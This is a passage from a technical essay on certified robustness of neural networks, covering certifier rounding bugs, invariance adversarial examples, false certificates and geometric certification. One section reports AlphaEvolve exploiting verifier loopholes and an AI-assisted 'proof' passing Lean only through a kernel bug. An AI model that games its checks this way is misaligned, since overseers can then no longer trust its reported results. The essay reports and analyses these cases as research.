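For the last column, the developer also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and replaces some of the worst-case estimates with the measured values. The CIFAR-10 network loses so much because its images are large vectors relative to the certified radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. A network of the same architecture for handwritten characters loses only about one point. Murray's method is also faster, computing the CIFAR-10 Lipschitz bounds in 19.5 seconds instead of many hours.

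The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the certifier that Murray ran is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, so its results still require some trust. He validated it by comparing its exact-arithmetic core with the Dafny version. His theory assumes standard rounding, so it doesn't cover specialised hardware routines that combine or approximate operations. In 16-bit arithmetic, the allowance for rounding error is so large that the method certifies nothing.

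### Does ordinary training find such errors?

None of these studies found ordinary training exploiting a fault in its own certifier. The GloRo networks are the best test, because their loss includes the Lipschitz constant as the faulty code computes it. Training could have lowered the computed constant by shrinking one layer and enlarging the next, but the certified scores were within a fraction of a point of the verified ones.

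A plausible reason is that, as long as the weights have a normal size, halving one layer and doubling the next changes neither the network's outputs nor the computed constant. The loss is flat in that direction, so gradient descent doesn't move the weights towards the bug. The bug lowers the loss noticeably only once a layer's weights are already tiny, so someone has to start the network with such weights. Tobler and colleagues warn that if an adversary does this, robust training may leave the flaw in place.

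Training for a higher certified score would reward Murray's rounding attack even less, because the attack doesn't raise the score. The number of certified MNIST images fell from 9,574 before the tampering to 9,549 after it. The adversary benefits because some of the remaining certificates are false.

Other kinds of search do exploit such faults. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes networks made only of linear layers, which in theory can compute nothing more than a single linear layer can. The researchers trained them with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. They were looking for weights that used rounding errors to perform nonlinear computation, and the search found them. It could do so because it scored the network as it actually ran, whereas the usual gradient formulas ignore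 rounding.

A developer can catch the cruder failures by attacking the certified images, since valid certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack. For the rescaled MNIST network, the certifier reported 98.42% certified accuracy, but attacks reduced accuracy to 13% or less. A certifier may pass this check and still be wrong, because attacks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each failed to find the adversarial examples that Zhou and colleagues had planted.

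### When the optimiser can change more than the weights

A search over network designs could find a certifier's bugs by accident. With the average-pooling bug, for example, a developer who compared architectures by certified accuracy could have found that certain pooling layers scored very well, and kept them. The search has to try only a few designs to find such a bug, whereas gradient descent would have to reach an unusual region of the weights.

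Systems that write code search much more widely. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, repeatedly edits a program and keeps the versions that score best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes instead of solutions. For example, when a quantity had to be positive everywhere but the verifier checked only a finite set of points, the system could exploit the gaps between them. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the researchers kept the scoring program fixed and let AlphaEvolve edit only the candidate solution. Some apparently perfect scores still came from weak tests or defects in the scoring. Denying the optimiser write access to the certifier is necessary to stop it from changing the score directly, but it can still exploit bugs already in the certifier.

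One response is to have a small, trusted program check certificates proposed by untrusted programs. *TorchLean* (2026) does this in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The developer defines the network once, and both the running code and the proofs use that definition. Outside solvers may supply bounds, but Lean recomputes the relevant steps and accepts the bounds only if they pass. A bug in a solver therefore can't produce a false certificate by itself.

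This means trusting Lean instead, which has had bugs of its own. In July 2026 its developers fixed two faults in its kernel, the core that accepts or rejects proofs. Either could let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. A researcher found one with the help of an OpenAI model, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The other came to light through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, as skybrian recounts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The proof passed the checker only by exploiting the bug. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report. An independent checker did not have this bug, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that one proof can exploit different bugs in two checkers at once.

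Changes to the arithmetic can invalidate a certificate even when the weights and the checker stay the same. An optimiser rewarded for speed might reorder sums or switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers after certification. Murray's guarantee covers any order of addition within a layer's sums, but only for the number format it was computed for. A developer who changes the format has to certify the network again, and Murray's method would currently certify none of it at 16 bits.

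## What if the right answer changes inside the certified region?

A valid certificate proves that the network gives the same label to every picture in the norm ball. If the ball contains a picture that belongs to another class, the certificate proves that the network mislabels that picture. Certified training encourages this mistake, because its loss is lowest when the network assigns the original label everywhere in the ball.

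*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports a certified network with this problem. The paper's definitions use a labelling oracle O, an imagined judge that gives each input its true label or rejects it as unrecognisable. For handwritten digits, O is in practice people's judgement of the picture. Let f be the classifier, x a picture it labels correctly, and x* an altered picture within ε of x.

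- x* is a sensitivity adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- x* is an invariance adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O does not reject x*.

The adversarial examples that earlier sections discussed are called sensitivity adversarial examples. Counting them as errors assumes that the true label is the same throughout the ball, and no verifier checks that assumption.

The term "invariance-based adversarial example" comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They replaced the visible content of ImageNet pictures while keeping all 1,000 output probabilities of an ordinary network the same, and they set no limit on how much a picture could change. Tramèr and colleagues added the limit ε because the attack is trivial without it. One could attack a picture of an eight by picking any unaltered digit that the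 network already mistakes for an eight.

A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), shows how easily a network can be robust by ignoring changes that matter. It considers an MNIST classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other, so the rounding undoes almost any change smaller than 0.5. An attacker with ε = 0.4 can still draw new strokes at 40% brightness on the black background. A person can see these strokes, but the rounding erases them before the network classifies the image.

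### 87% certified, 12% in agreement with people

Tramèr and colleagues automatically altered 100 random MNIST test images. For each image, their program searched the training images of other digits for a close match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved the test image towards that match, changing each pixel by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the same limit.

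Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the picture agreed on a new digit.

| Alteration | Pictures that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Automated, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 88% |
| Automated, a few pixels changed by any amount | 55% |

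(In the last row, the successful alterations changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average.)

The researchers ran these pictures through a network that Zhang and colleagues had trained with CROWN-IBP and certified at 87% accuracy for ε = 0.4. The network gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automated pictures, roughly as its certificates would suggest. Its label matched people's for only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made pictures, its label matched people's 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. These figures are consistent with the table, because people changed their label for 37% of the automated pictures and 88% of the hand-made ones, while the network almost never changed its own.

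The hand-made pictures started from a random sample of the test set, so they also work as an ordinary attack. Judged by human labels, the network's robust accuracy at this radius can't be much above 12%, with a sampling error of about nine points. Yet the certified figure of 87% is supposed to be a lower limit on that accuracy. There was no bug, and the theorem was true. Zhang and colleagues had proved that the network's label stays the same, but the specification wrongly treated an unchanged label as a correct one.

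The problem probably affects ordinary benchmark results too. At ε = 0.3, a standard radius for MNIST, the hand-made alterations changed the digit in 26% of pictures. All six MNIST networks that Mao and colleagues compared at that radius certified the same 91.8% of the test set. If that 26% rate holds for the whole test set, at least 18% of the images have certificates for a label that is wrong somewhere in the ball. The rate comes from only 50 pictures, but even a true rate of 15% would put the minimum at 7%. So on MNIST, the last few points of certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 are not worth pursuing.

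Robust training made networks worse on these pictures than no defence. Where people saw a new digit in the automated pictures at ε = 0.4, an undefended network agreed with them 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defence with 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks at that radius, agreed 8% of the time. These percentages come from only a few dozen pictures, but a second experiment shows the same pattern. Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained a series of networks with ε between 0 and 0.4, and the networks trained with larger ε agreed with people less often. Training at ε = 0.2 gave little protection against ordinary attacks at 0.3, with only 6% accuracy, but still made the network worse than an undefended one on invariance examples of that size.

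### Why no radius is right

Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest picture with a different true label. If the certified radius ε is larger than ε*(x), the region includes that picture, so a certified classifier gives both pictures the same label and gets at least one wrong. A smaller radius avoids this, but the certificate may then leave out larger changes that don't alter the true label.

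Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) give the example of an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball, altered in two ways. One change, with an ℓ2 size of 24.3, is almost invisible. The other, with a size of 23.2, removes the tennis ball and leaves a strawberry. Any ℓ2 ball around the original photograph that covers the harmless change also covers the harmful one. The researchers concede that the case is somewhat ambiguous, because the original contained both objects. Choosing a separate radius for each picture would not help here. It might help elsewhere, because they also found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others.

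Choosing too large a radius is a more serious error than choosing one that is too small. A small radius leaves some harmless changes unproved, but the network may still handle them correctly, whereas a network certified over too large a radius must give the wrong answer to some inputs. This is a good reason to choose a small radius for certified training, but it isn't a complete solution. Tramèr and colleagues report that even robustness to changes below ε = 0.1 made MNIST networks more vulnerable to larger invariance attacks.

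A measure of distance that avoids this problem may be hard to construct. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same true label are closer to x than any input with a different one. Their Lemma 4 states that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

The proof converts an aligned distance into a perfect classifier and vice versa. Given an aligned distance, we keep one labelled example of each of the ten digits and give any new digit the label of the nearest example. The example of the same digit is closer than the other nine, so this nearest-neighbour classifier is always right. Given a perfect classifier, we get an aligned distance by defining the distance between two inputs as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

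So anyone who could write down the ideal specification for digit recognition would not need to train a network. But the lemma is about a distance that orders every pair of inputs correctly, and a useful certificate needs only a region in which the true label doesn't change, even if the region leaves out many harmless changes. The lemma doesn't rule out such regions, or distances that are imperfect but much better than ℓ∞.

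### Why the test score does not fall

A network can miss such obvious changes and still do well on test images because the test set contains hardly any pictures like the altered ones. MNIST digits are upright, centred and almost purely black and white. In a dataset this uniform, some properties predict the label and are hard to change, but don't determine the right answer. Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features. They suggest the number of bright pixels as an example, since it predicts the digit eight fairly well in MNIST and changes of 0.4 per pixel have little effect on it.

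They also constructed a small mathematical model of the effect. The true class z is +1 or −1, and an input has a feature x₁ = z/2, whose sign defines the right answer. A second feature x₂ is also +1 or −1. In the world at large, x₂ is nearly unrelated to the class and matches it, say, 50.5% of the time. The people who assemble the dataset leave out unusual cases, and among the inputs that remain x₂ matches the class 99% of the time. (The model also has many weak features, which make ordinary classifiers fragile, and a little labelling error.) Now compare two classifiers at ε = 0.99:

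| Classifier | Accuracy on the dataset | Robust accuracy on the dataset | Accuracy in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | Nearly 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of x₂ | 99% | 99% | 50.5% |

An attacker can reverse the sign of x₁ with a change of just over 0.5, which also changes the right answer. The first classifier correctly changes its answer and scores zero, while the second scores 99% because no permitted change can reverse the sign of x₂. Robust training at this radius would favour the second classifier, and a test set drawn from the same tidy data would confirm the choice.

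In this model, developers who know that x₂ is irrelevant can fix the problem by randomising it in the training data, which forces the network to use x₁. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by rotating and shifting each training image before the attack altered it. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the invariance examples. Robustness at large ε also became harder to achieve, as expected when the true label changes inside the ball. However, networks trained at large ε still did worse than an undefended one.

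Developers can also train on invariance examples directly. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) first replicated the main effect with hand-made digits from the 2020 study. Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 raised a network's accuracy under ordinary attack from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its agreement with people on those digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of adversarial example at once gave 79.0% accuracy under attack and 71.0% agreement, which is a reasonable compromise but comes without any proof.

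This remedy depends on human labels. Rauter and colleagues had ten participants label the 500 altered digits used in training. When they instead retrained an ordinary network on altered digits with the labels that the generating program had assigned, its accuracy on normal test images fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. Many of the alterations had not changed the digit, as the human study above would suggest.

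### Text and graphs

The same trade-off appears in text. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) applied SAFER, a certified training method that randomly swaps words for synonyms, to the language model BERT on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training reduced the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%. But it raised the success rate of antonym attacks, which replace one word with its opposite and succeed if BERT keeps its answer, from 56% to 63%. The antonym rates are approximate because an opposite doesn't always change the right answer. The researchers then added a loss that pulls BERT's internal representation of a sentence towards its synonym version and away from its antonym version. Antonym attacks then succeeded about 34% of the time and synonym attacks 26%, so BERT lost much of its protection against synonyms.

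Human judgement is a weak point in all of these studies. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) avoided relying on it in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* by generating artificial networks of linked nodes, in which each node belongs to one of two classes and mostly links to its own kind. Because they knew how the data was generated, they could calculate a node's most likely class after any change to its links. In one setting, adding a single link changed the most likely class of 11.2% of nodes, and adding as many links as a node already had changed it for 60.0%. Under that larger limit, 30.3% of the robustness they measured in a standard graph classifier was robustness to changes that should have altered the answer. With a stronger attack the share was 11.4%, so the result depends a good deal on how it is measured.

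Gosch and colleagues also proved that, for classifying a newly added node, accuracy and robustness need not conflict if the specification follows the true class. Some of the accuracy loss in robust training may therefore come from the specification, since requiring the same answer throughout a fixed ball can mean requiring wrong answers. However, the theorem assumes that someone can compute the right answer for every altered input, which no one can do for photographs.

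### The radii used for photographs

The strongest evidence comes from MNIST at ε = 0.4, about thirteen times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large radii. For CIFAR-10, they cite other studies. One found that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, and another used changes of 32/255 to turn pictures of one class into another. Some defences already aimed at robustness to changes of 32/255.

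Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, place the boundary somewhat lower. They judge that changes of 8/255 are imperceptible, that at 16/255 some change what a person sees, and that at 32/255 many do. Raising ε from 8/255 to 16/255 in standard adversarial training cut clean accuracy from 81% to 65%. They attribute the drop to a conflict in the training objective, which requires the network to classify a frog as a frog even after it has been altered to look partly like a deer. Their own method relaxes this requirement for strongly altered pictures, but it uses the prediction of the network in training as a substitute for human judgement, so the standard for a correct answer depends partly on the network itself.

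Large distances between real images of different classes don't guarantee that the right answer stays the same within 8/255 of each image, although people commonly cite them as evidence that this radius is safe. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured these distances in four standard datasets and found that, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images, differently labelled images were always more than 2ε apart at the usual radii. Balls around images of different classes therefore don't overlap, and a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on these datasets. But the measurements don't cover images that are in the ball and not in the dataset. In the two-feature model above, the classes are also well separated, and the right answer still changes inside the ball.

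Later evidence suggests that 8/255 is not completely safe. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at that radius and fooled their best network on 2,629. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label those 2,629 altered images. The researchers classed 727 as invalid because at most one of the four gave the right label and no person did so with high confidence. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, they estimate human accuracy on the full attacked set at about 90%.

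Not all 727 pictures are invariance examples in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, which requires a recognisable new class. In 39% of them, about 280 pictures or 2.8% of the test set, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. A certificate at 8/255 would probably guarantee a wrong answer for these pictures. The true number could be higher, since the attack was designed to find the network's errors rather than changes in what people see. It could also be lower, because some of the originals were already hard to recognise. Certified accuracy at this radius is still only 35% to 40%, so the specification doesn't yet limit it.

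Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023) tested ℓ2 changes of up to 30 on larger photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Random changes of that size don't affect what people see. But when the researchers used an adversarially trained network to choose the changes, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. They could also steer people towards a chosen category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The certified ImageNet radii in earlier sections were at most 3, so these results don't cast doubt on those certificates.

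It does make a radius harder to check. Changes chosen with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, so someone who tested the radius with random noise and standard attacks would have concluded it was safe. Researchers found the harmful changes only once they had a fairly robust network to search with.

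## What is left unprotected outside the certified region?

A small certified region rarely contains a picture whose correct answer has changed, but it also excludes most of the ways a picture can change. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets an attacker move each colour value by up to two of its 256 brightness levels. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, an ℓ2 radius of 1 lets the attacker change every value by about two thirds of one level, or change a single value from its minimum to its maximum.

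Ordinary changes are much larger, as some simple arithmetic shows:

| Change to a 224 × 224 picture | Largest change to one value | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 10 levels | 10 levels | 15 |
| Shift a half-black, half-white picture sideways by one pixel | 255 levels | 26 |
| Put a white sticker on a black area of 20 × 20 pixels | 255 levels | 35 |

These changes can all leave what the picture shows the same, but they fall far outside the balls that anyone certifies on photographs. Rotating the picture by one degree moves the pixels at its edges by about two positions, so its effect is similar to the shift's. It isn't obvious how to define the ball for text. Text has no brightness levels, so researchers who use norm balls for it usually draw them around the numbers a network uses to represent the words.

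### Does robustness carry over to other changes?

A network may resist changes that its certificates don't cover. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, measured how often it does. They trained one network for an ℓ∞ ball and another for an ℓ2 ball, then tried to certify each for both. They also tested an ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of all the changes. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results:

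| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified, ℓ2 0.5 | Certified, ℓ1 1.0 | Certified in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE-Max | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |

The networks trained for one ball have little or no certified accuracy in the other. Each ball allows many changes that the other forbids, although some of the drop may come from the verifier.

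CURE trains on the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls together, applying SABR's combination of an attack and a small IBP box to each. CURE-Max trains on the larger of the two losses. CURE-Scratch adds a penalty that makes the two sets of bounds more alike on pictures the network already certifies in one ball. It also mixes in the part of an ordinary training update that points in a similar direction to its own. Compared with ℓ∞ training, it certifies over seven times as many pictures in all three balls and loses only about two points of clean accuracy. The ℓ1 ball played no part in the loss, so the gain in that ball is transfer.

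Robustness transferred unevenly to other kinds of change. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, a specialised verifier certified 27.8% of pictures for the ℓ∞ network, 36.6% for the ℓ2 network and about 34% for CURE-Scratch. When the attacker could combine a 2-degree rotation with a slight shear, the ℓ2 network's figure fell to zero and CURE-Scratch's was 39.6%. In a separate test where the attacker could rewrite any block of 2 × 2 pixels, neither single-norm CIFAR-10 network had any certified accuracy, and the best CURE variant had 16.0%.

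Jiang and colleagues also trained the language model BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive, using balls around its internal representations. The model was too large to certify, so they tested it with two attacks that substitute words. The ℓ∞ version withstood one attack on 16.8% of sentences and the other on 9.4%. CURE-Scratch raised these figures to 28.4% and 17.6%, but it still failed on most sentences under both attacks.

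Results are more favourable for accidental damage to pictures. For the CTBENCH benchmark, Mao and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, sets of test pictures with blur, noise, altered contrast and other corruptions that none of the networks had trained on. Certified training generally helped with blur, noise and pixelation, which change the picture only locally. It did worse than ordinary training when the brightness or contrast of the whole picture changed. A network's rank in certified accuracy did not strongly predict its rank on corrupted pictures, so raising certified accuracy further is not a dependable way to improve robustness to corruption.

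These comparisons divide accuracy on corrupted pictures by accuracy on clean ones, which favours networks with low clean accuracy. Suppose the MTL-IBP network for 8/255 keeps 90% of its clean accuracy under some corruption, and an ordinarily trained network keeps only 70%. The MTL-IBP network would label 49% of the corrupted pictures correctly and the ordinary one 64%, so the ordinary network would still be the better choice for use.

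### Certificates for wrong answers

Developers can also certify each input that a deployed network receives, as Wong and Kolter do, and have the network abstain when the proof fails. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves that a certified input gets the same label as the original picture if the attacker changed it by at most ε. The network may still have mislabelled the original, and the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes.

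An attacker can exploit this by moving a picture well outside the ball, into a region where the network gives the same wrong answer everywhere. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this in *Breaking certified defenses* with the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are large in ℓp distance but smooth, mostly in light and shade, so the picture still looks natural. Against smoothed classifiers, a version limited to greyscale changes succeeded on 98.5% of the validation pictures for which the classifier gave an answer, and a less restricted version always succeeded.

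The false certificates were often as strong as genuine ones. On CIFAR-10 with a noise level of σ = 0.5, the mean certified radius was 0.65 for the attacked pictures and 0.47 for unaltered ones. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the mean radius was smaller for the attacked pictures, 0.38 against 0.61, although the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes.

Ghiasi and colleagues found much the same with networks that Zhang and colleagues had trained using CROWN-IBP. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the larger networks gave on average 29% of unaltered pictures a correct label with a certificate. They gave 33% of the attacked pictures a wrong label with a certificate. (The second figure may include pictures that the networks mislabelled even before the attack.)

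Training for larger radii didn't solve the problem. The researchers repeated the attack on a smoothed classifier adversarially trained to enlarge its certified radii. The mean radius for unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 0.47 to 0.60, but attacked pictures still had a larger mean radius of 0.65. This is unsurprising because robust training rewards a constant label around each training picture and does nothing to prevent equally large regions with a constant wrong label elsewhere.

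The Shadow Attack needed large changes. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, tested whether smaller ones would work. They attacked three kinds of smoothed classifier on ImageNet: a single network, an ensemble of three, and DensePure, which removes noise with a diffusion model before classifying. For each combination of classifier and noise level, they chose 100 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly and certified. They limited the changes to an ℓ2 distance of between 2 and 10 and changed only the parts of each picture that most affected the classification.

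At σ = 0.25, when any wrong outcome counted as a success, the attack on the ensemble succeeded almost every time, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. Against DensePure, success ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the size of the change. These rates may overstate how often the attack obtained a false certificate, because Vo and colleagues count a success whenever the classifier no longer certifies a picture as its original class, which could include abstentions. In a stricter test, the attacker chose the wrong class in advance and succeeded only if the classifier certified the picture as that class. The attack still succeeded on more than 80% of pictures with the ensemble at σ = 0.25, compared with just over 20% for the Shadow Attack. Success rates were lower with more noise.

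In one of their examples, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40. The attack moved it an ℓ2 distance of 4, and the altered picture received a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23. That is the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.5 with the 1,000 noisy copies used in this study, so apparently every copy received the wrong label.

Both papers acknowledge that their attacks leave the theorem intact. Every picture within 1.23 of the altered picture does get the same label, but the original is 4 away, so the certificate doesn't cover it. Two certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so an attacker who wants a certificate this large for the wrong label has to move the picture by at least the sum of the two radii, 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63. The certificate therefore forces the attacker to make a larger change, but people may not notice it, and they can't use the radius as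 a measure of confidence that the label is right.

An attacker can also exploit a classifier that abstains when a proof fails. When Vo and colleagues attacked the single network at σ = 0.5 with changes of size 2, which were too small to produce many false certificates, the classifier abstained on 84% of the pictures. That might be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a system from working.

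### Do real attackers stay inside the ball?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers are seldom limited to small changes. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing case. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers create images from scratch, so there is no original image for a ball to surround. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

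The attacker may not need to alter anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the network gets one wrong. Defences that reduce clean accuracy make this easier. Each try would be about five times as likely to succeed against CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network for 8/255 as against the ordinarily trained network.

They also ran a small experiment on an adversarially trained MNIST network that had withstood every published attack within its ℓ∞ ball. When they let an attack change the background freely but not the digit, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across the picture typically produced an error within six tries. This is clear evidence that robustness inside the ball didn't extend beyond it, although it comes from one network with no certificates. The survey of attack scenarios dates from 2018 and is, as the researchers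 say, a sketch.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of it. He argued that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers will be present, and pointed to a way of calculating it. We can apply the same calculation to CTBENCH's results. Suppose the ordinary network gets 91.27% of CIFAR-10 pictures right without an attacker and none right with one. The MTL-IBP network for 8/255 gets 54.28% right without an attacker and at least 35.41% with one. It makes fewer errors overall only if attackers who stay inside the ball supply more than about half of the inputs. At 2/255, the threshold is about 16% because much less clean accuracy is lost. Both thresholds would be lower if errors under attack did more harm than other errors. Even so, the larger radius is very hard to justify for general use.

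The main defence of norm balls comes from Mangal and colleagues, several of whom design Lipschitz networks. They call ℓp robustness a minimal requirement for using a network where security matters, because a network whose answer can be altered by a change too small to see also fails any broader standard of robustness. This argument is sound for small radii, but it only shows that robustness in the ball is necessary. It doesn't show how much clean accuracy is worth giving up for that robustness, and the false certificates show that robustness in the ball isn't sufficient. Mangal and colleagues also say that certification ends the contest between attackers and defenders, but this is true only if attackers stay inside the ball. They acknowledge that the practical impact of this research is still unclear and that few developers have adopted certified defences.

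They call ℓp robustness the bedrock for other kinds of robustness. The transfer results above give this mixed support at best, since neither single-norm CIFAR-10 network could certify any image against a 2 × 2 patch. The argument is stronger as a claim about methods. A norm ball gives researchers a precise problem on which to compare training algorithms and test whether a proof technique works. Even Gilmer and colleagues accept that clear, measurable rules helped the field progress, and they report that Goodfellow and others first proposed small ℓp changes as a toy problem. They object that the best solutions optimised that measure directly and did not seem to generalise.

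Replacing the ball with a better region is difficult, however, because an ideal measure of distance would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Mangal and colleagues add that if a developer trained a second network to judge similarity, an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate worthless. They see more promise in changes that can be described with a few numbers, such as the angle of a rotation, because a verifier can put a small ball around those numbers instead of the pixels.

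## Can the certified region describe changes of meaning?

A certified region can follow a meaningful change if someone can write that change as a function of a few numbers. Let T(x, θ) be the picture that results from changing x by an amount θ, such as an angle of rotation, and let Θ be the permitted range of θ. The region is then the set {T(x, θ) : θ in Θ}, and the training objective becomes:

minimise over the weights the average over (x, y) of [ max over θ in Θ of loss(T(x, θ), y) ]

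A verifier can treat the transformation T as extra layers in front of the network, with the parameter θ as the input. A proof can then cover changes far larger than those in any norm ball that researchers certify on photographs. People still have to choose the parameter range Θ so that the right answer is the same throughout the region. This is easier for one rotation angle than for 3,072 separate colour values, but the range of angles may still need a limit, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9.

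### Rotation and the gaps between pixels

Brightness is the easy case, because a shift of β adds β to every input value. In the toy network from earlier sections, with the input (0.6, 0.4), the first hidden unit then receives 1.0 + 2β and the second receives 0.2 whatever β is. If β stays within ±0.2, the smallest margin is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2, IBP gave a lower bound of 0.

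Rotation is harder. To colour a pixel in the rotated picture, software works out where that pixel was in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones (bilinear interpolation). The weights depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. At the edge of a 28 × 28 digit, a rotation from −30 to 30 degrees moves the point about 15 pixels along an arc, and each time it enters a new square of pixels, the software averages a different set of four.

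Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on interpolated pixel values. Suppose a point lies a fraction a of the way from one white pixel to the next, where a is between 0 and 0.5 and white has the value 1. The interpolated value is (1 − a) × 1 + a × 1, which is always 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, the first between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so a plain white area appears to range from 0.5 to 1.5.

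Balunović, Baader and colleagues avoided this in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) by bounding the whole calculation at once. Their system, DeepG, finds two straight lines in θ that enclose each pixel's value. In one example, it sampled a pixel at five angles between 0 and π/4 and fitted the lower line 1.07 − 0.90θ beneath the five values. The true value could still fall below this line between the samples. DeepG used a limit on how fast the value can change to prove that the line is at most 0.10 too high, then lowered it by that amount to 0.97 − 0.90θ. An ordinary verifier then uses the lines as its description of the input.

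On 100 MNIST test pictures with rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of the pictures that the network classified correctly, and intervals certified 7.1%. For shifts of up to two pixels horizontally and vertically, the figures were 77% and 0%. The researchers measured these bounds but didn't train the network on them. They trained it on randomly altered pictures and on adversarial pixel noise, which raised the certified share for two-pixel shifts from 12% to 77% without reducing clean accuracy.

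DeepG divides the range of angles into pieces and certifies each piece separately. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) reformulated the method for graphics processors as Super-DeepG. On the same network, Super-DeepG certified 86 of the first 100 MNIST test pictures with pieces 6 degrees wide and 98 with pieces 1 degree wide. Those 98 were all the pictures that the network labelled correctly, so the 12 earlier failures came from the proof and not from the network. At that width, Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per picture, while DeepG, which can't use a graphics processor, took 211 seconds.

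### Training on the geometric bound

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, trained on a geometric bound directly. Their method, Certified Geometric Training (CGT), goes back to intervals because they need so little computation. At each step it draws a random angle θ, computes an interval for every pixel over a narrow range θ ± ν, and passes the intervals through the network with IBP:

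loss = κ × loss at T(x, θ) + (1 − κ) × certified loss over θ ± ν

The interpolation weights depend on the angle and the picture's size but not on its colours, so the program computes them once for a whole batch. Each training step bounds the loss over only part of Θ, but over many steps the random angles cover the range. After training, a verifier checks the full range in small pieces.

The table compares CGT with the DeepG networks, using Super-DeepG's finer pieces for the latter.

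| Network and rotation | Bound in the training loss? | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
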